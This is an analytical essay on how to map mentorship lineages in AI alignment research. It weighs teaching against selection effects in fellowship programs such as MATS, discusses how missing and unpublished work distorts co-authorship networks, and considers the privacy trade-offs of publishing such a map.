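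A manager who joined ten short projects to provide computing power would produce the same kind of cluster as a mentor. Even if everyone in the cluster works on the same problem, the mentor may not have taught it to them.

### Four explanations of one cluster

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | The mentor changed what the mentees work on | Mentees move toward the mentor's topic more than similar applicants who did not get in |
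| Selection | Mentor and mentees chose each other because they already thought alike | Mentees' writing from before the program already resembles the mentor's |
| Shared topic | The topic was attracting everyone | Similar researchers with no tie to the mentor moved the same way |
| Shared employer or funder | An organization set the agenda for both | Mentees' topics change when they change jobs or grants |

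Suppose ten fellows join a mentor who works on interpretability. Two of them worked on it before the program, and eight do a year later. The first two reflect selection, and the mentor may have persuaded the other six. Suppose also that among ten similar applicants whom the mentor turned down, the number working on interpretability rose from two to five. Three of the six fellows would then probably have switched anyway. If two more switched because they took jobs at the mentor's company, which assigns new staff to interpretability, teaching is the best explanation for only one fellow.

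One of these explanations can also lead to another. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the strongest hiring signal was having worked with a candidate directly or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. A mentor could therefore change a mentee's research without teaching them anything, by recommending them for a job at the mentor's own organization, which then sets their topic.

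A program's preferences also affect which clusters can form. For winter 2024-25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS expected to accept only 80. It wanted to use experts' opinions of different research directions to choose among the mentors. A cluster may therefore be large because the experts liked its topic, not because its mentor was unusually persuasive.

### How similar are fellows to their mentors at the start?

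There is good evidence of selection at MATS. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers. On the empirical track, a score determined which applicants could apply to individual mentors' streams. Half of the score came from research skills, which MATS multiplied by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone with 80 out of 100 in every category would score 80 with directly relevant experience but 64 with distant experience. The streams then ranked the remaining applicants. So even before they met their mentors, fellows on this track probably resembled them more than the average applicant did.

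Some fellows have also had help from others in the field. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams were more likely to rank applicants with a reference from an AI safety organization. Many of these applicants had presumably worked with the person who recommended them. If so, the official mentor's cluster includes people someone else had already partly trained.

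A program can select for relevant experience without being able to tell who will do well. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort. Coding test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. The ratings cover only people good enough to be admitted, which makes prediction harder, but the results suggest that applicants with similar scores are close to interchangeable. That would help anyone comparing those who just got in with those who just missed out.

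### Do programs make universities look central?

Fellowship programs may also distort maps of institutions. In a comment to the Columbia students, Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that universities might look central in their canon partly because these programs borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that the result could be an artifact. They added that fellows might list their graduate school as their affiliation, which would credit a university for work done elsewhere. They promised to check how common this was.

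Suppose three papers each have two fellows and one mentor from the same company, and each pair of fellows comes from a different university. If the map uses the affiliations as printed, each university has a link to the company, with a weight of ln(1 + 2 × 1), or about 1.1, under the students' formula. If the map-maker assigns the fellows to the program instead, the three links become a single link between the program and the company, with a weight of about 3.3, leaving the universities with no links to the company.

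The recoding would need each author's employer or university, any program they were in when they did the work, and their role in it. The students could then build the network in three ways:

1. with affiliations as printed
2. with fellows assigned to their program but mentors left at their employers
3. with both fellows and mentors assigned to the program

If universities fell sharply in the second version, their centrality would come largely from fellows' student affiliations. If they fell only in the third, their centrality would come from professors who mentor in programs. This would be harder to call an artifact, because a professor brings knowledge from the university even when the project belongs to MATS. If universities still ranked highest in all three versions, Kidd's explanation would be wrong for this set of papers.

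A quicker check is to count how many of the 200 papers came from programs. Kidd expected that many program papers were missing from the canon. If it includes only a few, reassigning their authors can't change the ranking much, although adding the missing papers might.

The same recoding would test the students' other main finding, that people with several affiliations keep the network connected. A doctoral student who lists a university on one paper and MATS on the next appears to have moved between institutions, even if they never left the university. The students describe most multi-affiliation authors as mid-career movers, so fellows probably don't explain the whole pattern.

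### Do programs connect people?

Fellows can link mentors who have never worked together. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Among MATS fellows, 15.1% had done another fellowship before and 6.9% did one after, whereas at ERA, another research fellowship, 9.5% had done one before and 20.2% did one after. A map based only on the MATS roster would therefore miss an earlier program, and probably an earlier mentor, for about one fellow in seven.

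People seem to move mainly between programs on similar subjects. Clay counted 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI, an AI governance program, but only six between ERA and MATS, even though the dataset has nearly twice as many MATS profiles as GovAI ones. Among technical programs, MATS and SPAR had the strongest link, also with 13 moves. If this pattern holds, programs connect mentors within technical research or within governance more than they connect the two fields.

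The counts are rough. The dataset has nine moves between GovAI and the policy program IAPS, but lists only four IAPS fellows who did any other fellowship. Clay also counted only fellowships listed on LinkedIn, and estimated that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. One commenter noted that MATS claimed 446 alumni, while Clay had found 218. People who left the field may be less likely to list a safety fellowship, and Clay suspected that fellows often leave out less prestigious programs, which would hide some moves.

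Missing profiles are a bigger problem for Clay's preliminary estimate that 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. If only half of the missing alumni do, the true figure would be between 60% and 65%.

Surveys can show what fellows think they gained. In 2025, 123 alumni answered a MATS survey that included a question about how the program had helped them.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
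| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skills were the most common single answer in the MATS alumni survey. MATS concluded that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, which is true if the résumé, connections and references are added together. The survey therefore supports both teaching and career help as explanations for a cluster. It doesn't show whether the skills came from the mentor or changed what anyone worked on.

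The respondents chose to take part, and MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni. Self-selection could also have skewed the earlier survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which only 46% of alumni answered. Of those who did, 63% had met a research collaborator. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the others had met one, to 83%, if all of them had.

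Scholars in the summer 2023 cohort told MATS that they had met five potential collaborators on average, but the standard deviation was 6.8. With a spread that large, a few scholars who met many more probably raised the average, and many would have met fewer than five.

### How have large studies separated training from selection?

Researchers who study university mentors face the same problem, and they have far more data. Three large studies each deal with part of it.

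#### Shuffling students between mentors

Malmgren and colleagues studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They used the shuffled networks described earlier to test whether people who train many students have students who do the same. When a mentor had at least ten students, those from the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more students than expected, while those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

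The result held in a second version of the shuffling that also kept the age gap between mentor and student. A mentor's permanent qualities can't easily explain it either, because early and late students had the same kind of mentor. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy mentors may give each student less attention as their careers go on, or that ambitious students may seek out these mentors early in the mentors' careers and less ambitious students may come later.

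Shuffling can't separate teaching from selection, because either would make the real network differ from the shuffled ones. When the study came out, co-author Luís Amaral told R&D World (2010) that mentorship clearly plays a role. The study itself makes a more cautious claim, which fits its evidence better.

#### Following students with two mentors

Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied life scientists who had one mentor for their doctorate and another for their postdoctoral training. They found 18,856 sets of a trainee and two mentors, but missing data left only 2,109 for their final model. They measured how similar two people's research was by comparing the wording of their abstracts, and excluded papers the two had written together because these would automatically have made their research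 look alike.

Trainees were more likely to continue in academia if their two mentors worked on different things and their own work was close to that of the postdoctoral mentor. Their odds of continuing also rose by 8.9% for each additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade.

Liénard and colleagues then tested whether successful trainees' moves to more prolific mentors or more thriving areas of research could explain the importance of the postdoctoral mentor. Adding these possibilities to the model didn't improve its predictions, which makes both explanations less likely. But they didn't test selection by mentors, who may have picked the applicants with the best prospects.

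The method would be harder to use in alignment, because a newcomer whose only paper is with their mentor would have no text left to compare once joint papers were removed. Application essays and old forum posts could be used instead and, unlike later papers, would show what the newcomer thought before the program.

Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists and found that students with several supervisors later trained more students of their own. When the supervisors worked on different subjects, students were more likely to train many people but also more likely to train nobody. Alignment fellows with several mentors might follow a similar pattern.

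#### Comparing mentors who looked the same

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, made the most direct attempt to hold students' talent constant. Their data covered 37,157 mentors and students. They reasoned that mentors with the same record and reputation should attract equally good students, so they matched mentors on 11 attributes, including discipline, citations, university rank and number of students. In each group of six matched mentors, one later won a scientific prize, and students who joined before the prize couldn't have chosen the mentor because of it.

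Before other adjustments, students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. After Ma and colleagues controlled for factors such as students' citations and how much they wrote with their mentors, these ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4.

The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that they started out equally promising. Students of the other mentors even had more citations for about the first ten years, and fewer after that. Among students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, the unadjusted ratios were similar, at 5.7 and 4.3. These students are unlikely to have anticipated the prize.

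The design has two main weaknesses. Students may notice that a mentor is brilliant before it shows up in citations or prizes, so the best students could still have chosen the future winners. A prizewinning mentor may also help former students win a prize by nominating them or introducing them to the right people. Ma and colleagues think that future prizewinners pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem, but they measured the students' success, not what the students learned.

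Their results also complicate the idea that a close-knit cluster is a sign of good mentoring. Students did better if they worked on different topics from their mentors, whereas Liénard and colleagues found that similarity to a postdoctoral mentor was associated with staying in academia. Both findings could be true, since the qualities that help someone get a research job may differ from those that win prizes.

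### Which designs could alignment researchers copy?

Shuffling is the easiest method to copy. A map-maker could repeatedly swap fellows between mentors in the same cohort and check whether real pairs have more similar topics than random ones. Swapping only fellows who had applied to the same streams would also remove some of the selection effect.

Ma and colleagues' design would be difficult to apply to MATS. They could match mentors on 11 attributes because they had tens of thousands of people to choose from, but MATS has about 100 mentors per cohort, so few would match closely.

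A better option is to compare applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. If the two groups were nearly identical when they applied, later differences between them are probably due to the program. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that none of the programs it examined had published such a study.

The choice of cutoff matters. In summer 2026, MATS let roughly the top 600 applicants by score apply to individual streams. This cutoff is a poor place to compare applicants because the streams ranked almost none of the people just above it, so most people near the cutoff didn't get in, whichever side they were on. The cutoff also wasn't strict. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes applicants who advanced by other routes despite lower scores.

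A study could more usefully compare the last applicant each mentor accepted with the first one that mentor turned down. Both wanted to work with the same mentor, who thought well of both, so selection and the topic's general popularity should affect them about equally. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list that summer, so it already has names for much of the comparison group.

The sample would be small. With 60 such pairs, if half of the rejected applicants later worked on the mentor's topic, a study could reliably detect an effect only if about three-quarters of the accepted applicants did. Combining four cohorts of that size would reduce the smallest detectable difference from about 25 percentage points to 12. Some rejected applicants would also find similar mentors in other programs, which would make the effect of mentoring look smaller than it is.

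A lottery among the best applicants would give stronger evidence, but Kidd has argued against one. Mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and MATS's most important results often take 6 to 18 months to appear. Comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff avoids the first objection because it uses decisions that mentors have already made.

Any of these studies would need to track what people work on, not just whether they have a job in AI safety. To separate the effect of teaching from that of a shared employer, researchers could analyze fellows who went to organizations with no tie to their mentor as their own group. The results would only be suggestive, since fellows who leave a mentor's circle may have been less interested in the mentor's ideas to begin with.

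Chance events could also help. According to MATS, three mentors' streams dropped out before or during the summer 2026 selection. Anyone who had applied to one of them wanted to work with that mentor but couldn't, probably for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Three streams are too few for statistics, but someone could still ask those applicants what they work on now.

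## How much of the work leaves no public record, and what can fill the gap?

All the maps so far depend on what people chose to publish. Much alignment work is never published, and nobody has a good estimate of how much. The closest figure comes from the 2002 study mentioned earlier, which looked at a different field and found that about half of collaborations led to neither authorship nor an acknowledgment.

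### Why records go missing

| Cause | What a map misses | Where a trace might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Private documents and chat | Who proposed an idea, and who argued against it | Old drafts and message archives, if their owners release them |
| Conversation in shared offices | Daily advice between people who never write together | The memories of those present |
| Unpublished research inside companies | Whole teams and their supervisors | Later papers, staff biographies |
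| Deliberate non-disclosure | Results, and sometimes the question itself | Statements about the policy, later releases |
| Failed projects | Mentoring that ended without a paper | Grant records, program rosters |
| Pseudonyms | The connection between a person's posts and papers | The person, if willing |

The best-known case of deliberate non-disclosure is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organizations. In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning staff would release a result only after a specific decision to publish it. Two years later it reported that this research had largely failed. Outsiders still don't know most of what the staff tried, and someone who learned to do research there in those years may have no papers from that time.

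Companies also have commercial reasons to keep research private. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, so fewer of them face a university's pressure to publish. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of openness for the field, but its four-level disclosure scale still allows for commercial confidentiality and for findings that could help someone cause harm.

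Published papers can also leave out part of the work behind them. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that only one met the standard for complete reporting. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be from 2% to 40%. The sample can't include projects that never produced a paper.

### How much do conference papers miss?

The amount of public work that a narrow corpus leaves out is easier to measure. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference tracker, only five are about model organisms, which are AI systems that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the problem. Two are about AI welfare, or whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Nine are about control, which aims to prevent harm even from AI systems that are trying to cause it.

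These low counts understate how much work is done on these subjects. The tracker gives each paper only one category, so a study of a deliberately deceptive model might be counted among its 34 papers on scheming and deception instead of under model organisms. Much of the work also appears outside the conferences it covers. The hand-built genealogy that traced reward modeling back to *Concrete Problems* lists six events involving model organisms between 2024 and mid-2026, which is more than the number of papers on them that the tracker found in eight years of conferences.

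The same genealogy counts 3,813 safety papers on arXiv in 2025, while the tracker found 744 at that year's conferences. The two use different definitions of safety, but even if all 744 were among the 3,813, about four in five of the arXiv papers would not have appeared at those conferences.

All of that work is public, so it gives little evidence of how much stays private. A survey could ask researchers what became of their last five projects, which would cover failures and confidential work as well as papers. People bound by confidentiality could say that a project existed without describing it.

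### What missing data does to a network

*Effects of missing data in social networks* (Kossinets, 2006) treated a real co-authorship network as complete, then deleted parts of it to see what would change. The network contained 16,726 physicists and 22,016 papers posted between 1995 and 1999. The table shows what share of papers or authors could be removed at random before a measure was off by more than 10%.

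| Measure | Papers | Authors | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of co-authors | 14% | 10% | Too low |
| Size of the largest component | 15% | 8% | Too low |
| Clustering | 25% | Over 50% | Too high when papers are missing |

Clustering here means how often two people who share a co-author have also written with each other. The network could lose more papers than authors because many papers only repeat links that other papers already show. Kossinets estimated this redundancy at 38%. Redundancy is probably lower in safety research, since 78% of the authors in Roytburg and Miller's corpus had only one paper, so a safety map may tolerate even less loss.

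An example from Kossinets helps explain why clustering rises when papers are missing. Suppose A, B and C write one paper, C, D and E write a second, and D, E, F and G write a third. There are 26 cases in which two people share a co-author, and in 18 of them (69%) the two have also written together. Without the second paper, the network splits into two groups in which everyone has written with everyone else, and the figure rises to 100%.

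Missing papers can make a field look more cliquish than it is. The Columbia students called the leading companies insular, and Roytburg and Miller found a division between safety and ethics. Both findings would be weaker if unpublished projects crossed these boundaries, and stronger if they stayed within a company or field.

In *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006) added and deleted nodes and edges at random in random networks. They found that the accuracy of centrality measures, which score individual nodes, declined smoothly and predictably as the errors increased. They suggest that researchers could therefore put confidence intervals around these scores. A map might report, for example, that someone probably ranks between 5th and 40th, which would discourage readers from making too much of a single position.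 But this result applies to random errors in random networks, and the records missing from alignment research probably aren't missing at random.

### Losing one mentor or one institution

Suppose Ines trained Karl and Lena, Lena mentored Omar, and Omar mentored Priya and Jun. These six people form ten pairs of ancestor and descendant, counting indirect ones such as Ines and Jun. If Lena works at a company and publishes nothing, a map built from papers would show two lineages, one containing Ines and Karl and the other containing Omar, Priya and Jun. Only three of the ten pairs would remain, and Omar would look like the founder of the second lineage.

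| Missing person | Pairs that remain |
|---|---|
| Karl | 9 |
| Priya or Jun | 7 |
| Ines | 5 |
| Lena | 3 |
| Omar | 2 |

If one of the six, chosen at random, were missing, an average of 5.5 pairs would remain. More pairs are lost when the missing person is in the middle of the chain, as a senior researcher at a secretive company may well be.

Links also tend to go missing in groups. Kossinets points out that people form ties by taking part in the same activities, so overlooking one activity removes all the ties formed there. Leaving out an unpublished project with ten people could remove 45 links, one for each pair.

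According to *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures*, centrality measures are generally more reliable when the missing people tend to come from the same community than when they are missing at random. This is probably because the rest of the network stays largely intact. But betweenness became less reliable in scale-free networks, where a few people have many links and most have few. If alignment has a similar structure, leaving out one company could distort betweenness, which the Columbia students used to identify connectors.

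Researchers can sometimes correct for uneven gaps. *Non-Randomly Sampled Networks* (Hsieh, Ko and colleagues, 2018) shows that the resulting bias depends on which groups are more likely to be missing, and adapts a method called post-stratification to reduce it. In an ordinary survey, this method gives extra weight to people from underrepresented groups. It requires an estimate of each group's true size, which staff lists might provide for some companies. The correction could improve an estimate of how many mentors people have on average, but it couldn't identify who mentored whom.

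Pseudonyms can break a lineage even when every document is public. If Lena wrote papers with Ines under her own name but advised Omar under a pseudonym, she would appear as two people, and the chain from Ines to Omar would break. *Measurement error in network data* treats splitting one person into two as a separate kind of error from missing data. In its simulations on an online social network and a citation network, most kinds of error tended to distort network measures more where links were very unequally distributed and clustering was high. Co-authorship networks usually have both features.

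### What can ethnography recover?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study how AI safety researchers produce and spread knowledge. Their approach is ethnographic, which means studying how a community lives and works, often by spending time in it. They examine AI forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community-building through online forums and career advice. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the long-term future, and existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

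Some of what looks like a mentor's influence may have come from the community. For example, a student might join a university group, read *Superintelligence* and follow online debates before deciding to work on AI risk. By the time the student finds a mentor, they may already hold the assumptions that someone reading a map of mentors and students would attribute to the mentor. The map can't show this earlier influence because it doesn't link students to their reading or their peers.

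Ethnography can also show when a link means less than it seems to. In an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed said that some computer science professors used FTX Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching. She said they saw it as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. A map based on funding would place these professors in the community whether or not they shared its assumptions.

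However, the study examines how a community sustains itself, not who taught whom. Much of the activity it covers is public, so it does not recover most private conversations. Treating the field as one community can also hide internal disagreements that matter for telling lineages apart.

Claims about a community's influence can also go further than the evidence. In the same interview, the philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the movement who now criticizes it, claimed that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all emerged directly from a group of related ideologies. Torres said Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind because of an idea about superintelligence they had encountered in the movement. This may be true, and a citation network would probably miss it. But Hassabis and Legg could also have joined the movement because they already found the idea convincing, the same selection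 problem that affects mentors and fellows. Letters or notes from before they joined would help settle the question.

Fieldwork can reach conversations that leave no documents. According to Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun attends parties and conferences in Silicon Valley's AI subcultures and interviews people off the record. People may speak more freely on those terms, but a map-maker couldn't publish a named link based on what they said.

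### Interviews and the problem of memory

An interviewer can ask researchers directly who changed their minds. The field already has some interviews, but they had a different purpose. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on conversations with experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how advanced AI might develop, what could reduce the risk and what mistakes the community had made. The project's summary, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, reports 17 interviews and more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected. This is some evidence that views in the community are not uniform.

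The interviewer asked participants to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to other people's opinions. That is sensible for collecting independent views, but someone studying lineages would need to ask whose opinions participants had adopted, and when. The project's acknowledged limits include selection bias, the interviewer's own interpretation and a delay before the write-up. The questions changed as the interviews went on, so differences between early and late answers may partly reflect those changes.

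Memory is another source of error. Kossinets cites research from the 1980s showing that when people are asked about their contacts, they may describe the relationships they perceive instead of the interactions that took place. The size of the discrepancy depends on the time elapsed, but not in a simple way. Someone recalling a 2016 conversation today also knows which ideas succeeded, so they might remember a suggestion from a now-famous researcher and forget one from a colleague who left the field.

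Interviewing the mentor and student separately would reveal some of these errors, and dated drafts or messages could help when the two disagree. Asking both would also reduce the missing data when people don't reply, because Lena can still name Omar if he ignores the survey. In Kossinets's simulations, a 70% response rate kept the average number of contacts within about 10% of its true value, as long as one person's report was enough to create a link.

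Limiting how many people each respondent can name may do more damage. The physicists had an average of 5.7 co-authors. For a similar level of accuracy, a survey that accepted links reported by only one person would have to let each respondent name about nine people. If both people had to report the link, the limit would be about 31, because a few physicists had far more co-authors than the average. Researchers have fewer mentors than co-authors, so the numbers for alignment would be smaller, but a prolific mentor could still have more students than a short form allows. The best compromise is probably to accept links reported by only one person and label them as unconfirmed.

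### A history built by hand

A hand-built history can combine documents, interviews and publication counts. The genealogy mentioned earlier lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, with a source and the compiler's level of confidence for each.

Research directions often continue after they drop out of the record. The last event listed under reward modeling is from 2017, although the research continued as RLHF. Value learning had stopped producing listed events by 2021, but papers continued to appear on arXiv. The compiler describes these directions as absorbed into other research, so a map that followed only their names would end both lineages too early.

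Some research directions do seem to have faded. The compiler's main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. Recorded events become rarer after 2021, and the last one is MIRI's 2024 move from research to communications and policy. The compiler thinks abstract theory stopped convincing donors once large language models arrived. That is plausible, but a policy of not publishing would also reduce the number of recorded events, and the counts can't distinguish the two explanations.

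The compiler warns that the number of events reflects how much was collected, not how much happened. The table has nine events for 2005 to 2013 and 82 for 2024 to mid-2026, even without counting grants and investments. This is partly because the compiler searched recent years in much more detail.

This also affects the reported shift from philosophy to experiments. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in the first period to 6% in the last, but the first period had only nine events. The compiler also took the 2024 and 2025 research milestones from the Shallow Review, which covers technical safety and so favors technical events. The field probably did become more experimental, but the table may exaggerate the change.

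Even funding records are incomplete. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety in 2022 by one estimate, but the genealogy traces only $18.7 million to named grants. If the estimate is right, about 40% of the money went to people or projects that the table doesn't identify.

Small changes to the search terms can also change the publication counts a lot. The search for interpretability papers originally included the word "interpretability" on its own, which brought in a lot of ordinary machine-learning research, and dropping it reduced the count severalfold. The narrower search, which uses terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders", found 69 papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. The compiler trusts the shape of the curve more than the exact numbers. But some of the remaining terms became popular only during those years, so the search may miss earlier work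 on the same questions and make the growth look steeper than it was.

The table mostly tracks organizations and names grant recipients only in free-text descriptions, so it's hard to tell which researchers a funder supported. But its format would suit a record of mentoring, with one claimed link per row, along with dates, a source and a level of confidence. The link between Lena and Omar could come from an interview and be marked as less certain than one from a roster. Either of them could later ask for a correction.

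### Should anyone publish a map of people?

Filling these gaps would make a map more accurate but also more intrusive. Matching a pseudonym to a real name could expose someone who had good reasons to keep them separate. Recording failed projects would help correct the bias toward success, but it could publicly link a newcomer to a failure for years. Even public facts can reveal more when combined. For example, a program's roster and a list of papers can together show who left with nothing published.

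A map could also help people with bad intentions. Kossinets discusses the use of network analysis in criminal investigations, where one researcher judged betweenness to be probably the most useful measure. Investigators can use this score to find the people who connect a criminal group, and a hacker or a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose whom to target in a research field.

If mentors are ranked by their number of descendants, a funder or employer might treat the ranking as a measure of quality, although it also depends on how many students a program assigned to each mentor and how many of those students published. Mentors would then have a reason to take on more people than they could help, or to ask for authorship they hadn't earned. This would disproportionately hurt researchers whose work leaves few public records, including those bound by confidentiality.

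The strongest argument for publishing a map is that insiders already have one in their heads. Funders and hiring managers rely on trusted colleagues to tell them who trained whom and whose recommendation to believe. Newcomers without those contacts have to guess. A public map would give them some of the same information and credit mentors who rarely co-author papers.

It would also help people find independent reviewers. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot study cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to disprove its central claim. Someone arranging such a check would want to know whether the reviewer had trained under one of the authors, and co-authorship records alone wouldn't always show this.

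There is also a case for collecting the information soon. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the earliest organization in the genealogy, closed in April 2024. Its former staff can still describe who influenced them, but their memories will become less reliable and some of their documents will disappear.

A public map seems worth making if it includes only links that the people involved have already made public or agreed to share. It should give a source for each link, match pseudonyms to people only with permission, and avoid ranking individuals. Researchers could use confidential interviews to estimate the number of missing links without naming anyone. People should be able to ask to be removed, but the map should report how many have done so, because those who opt out may have the most unpublished work.
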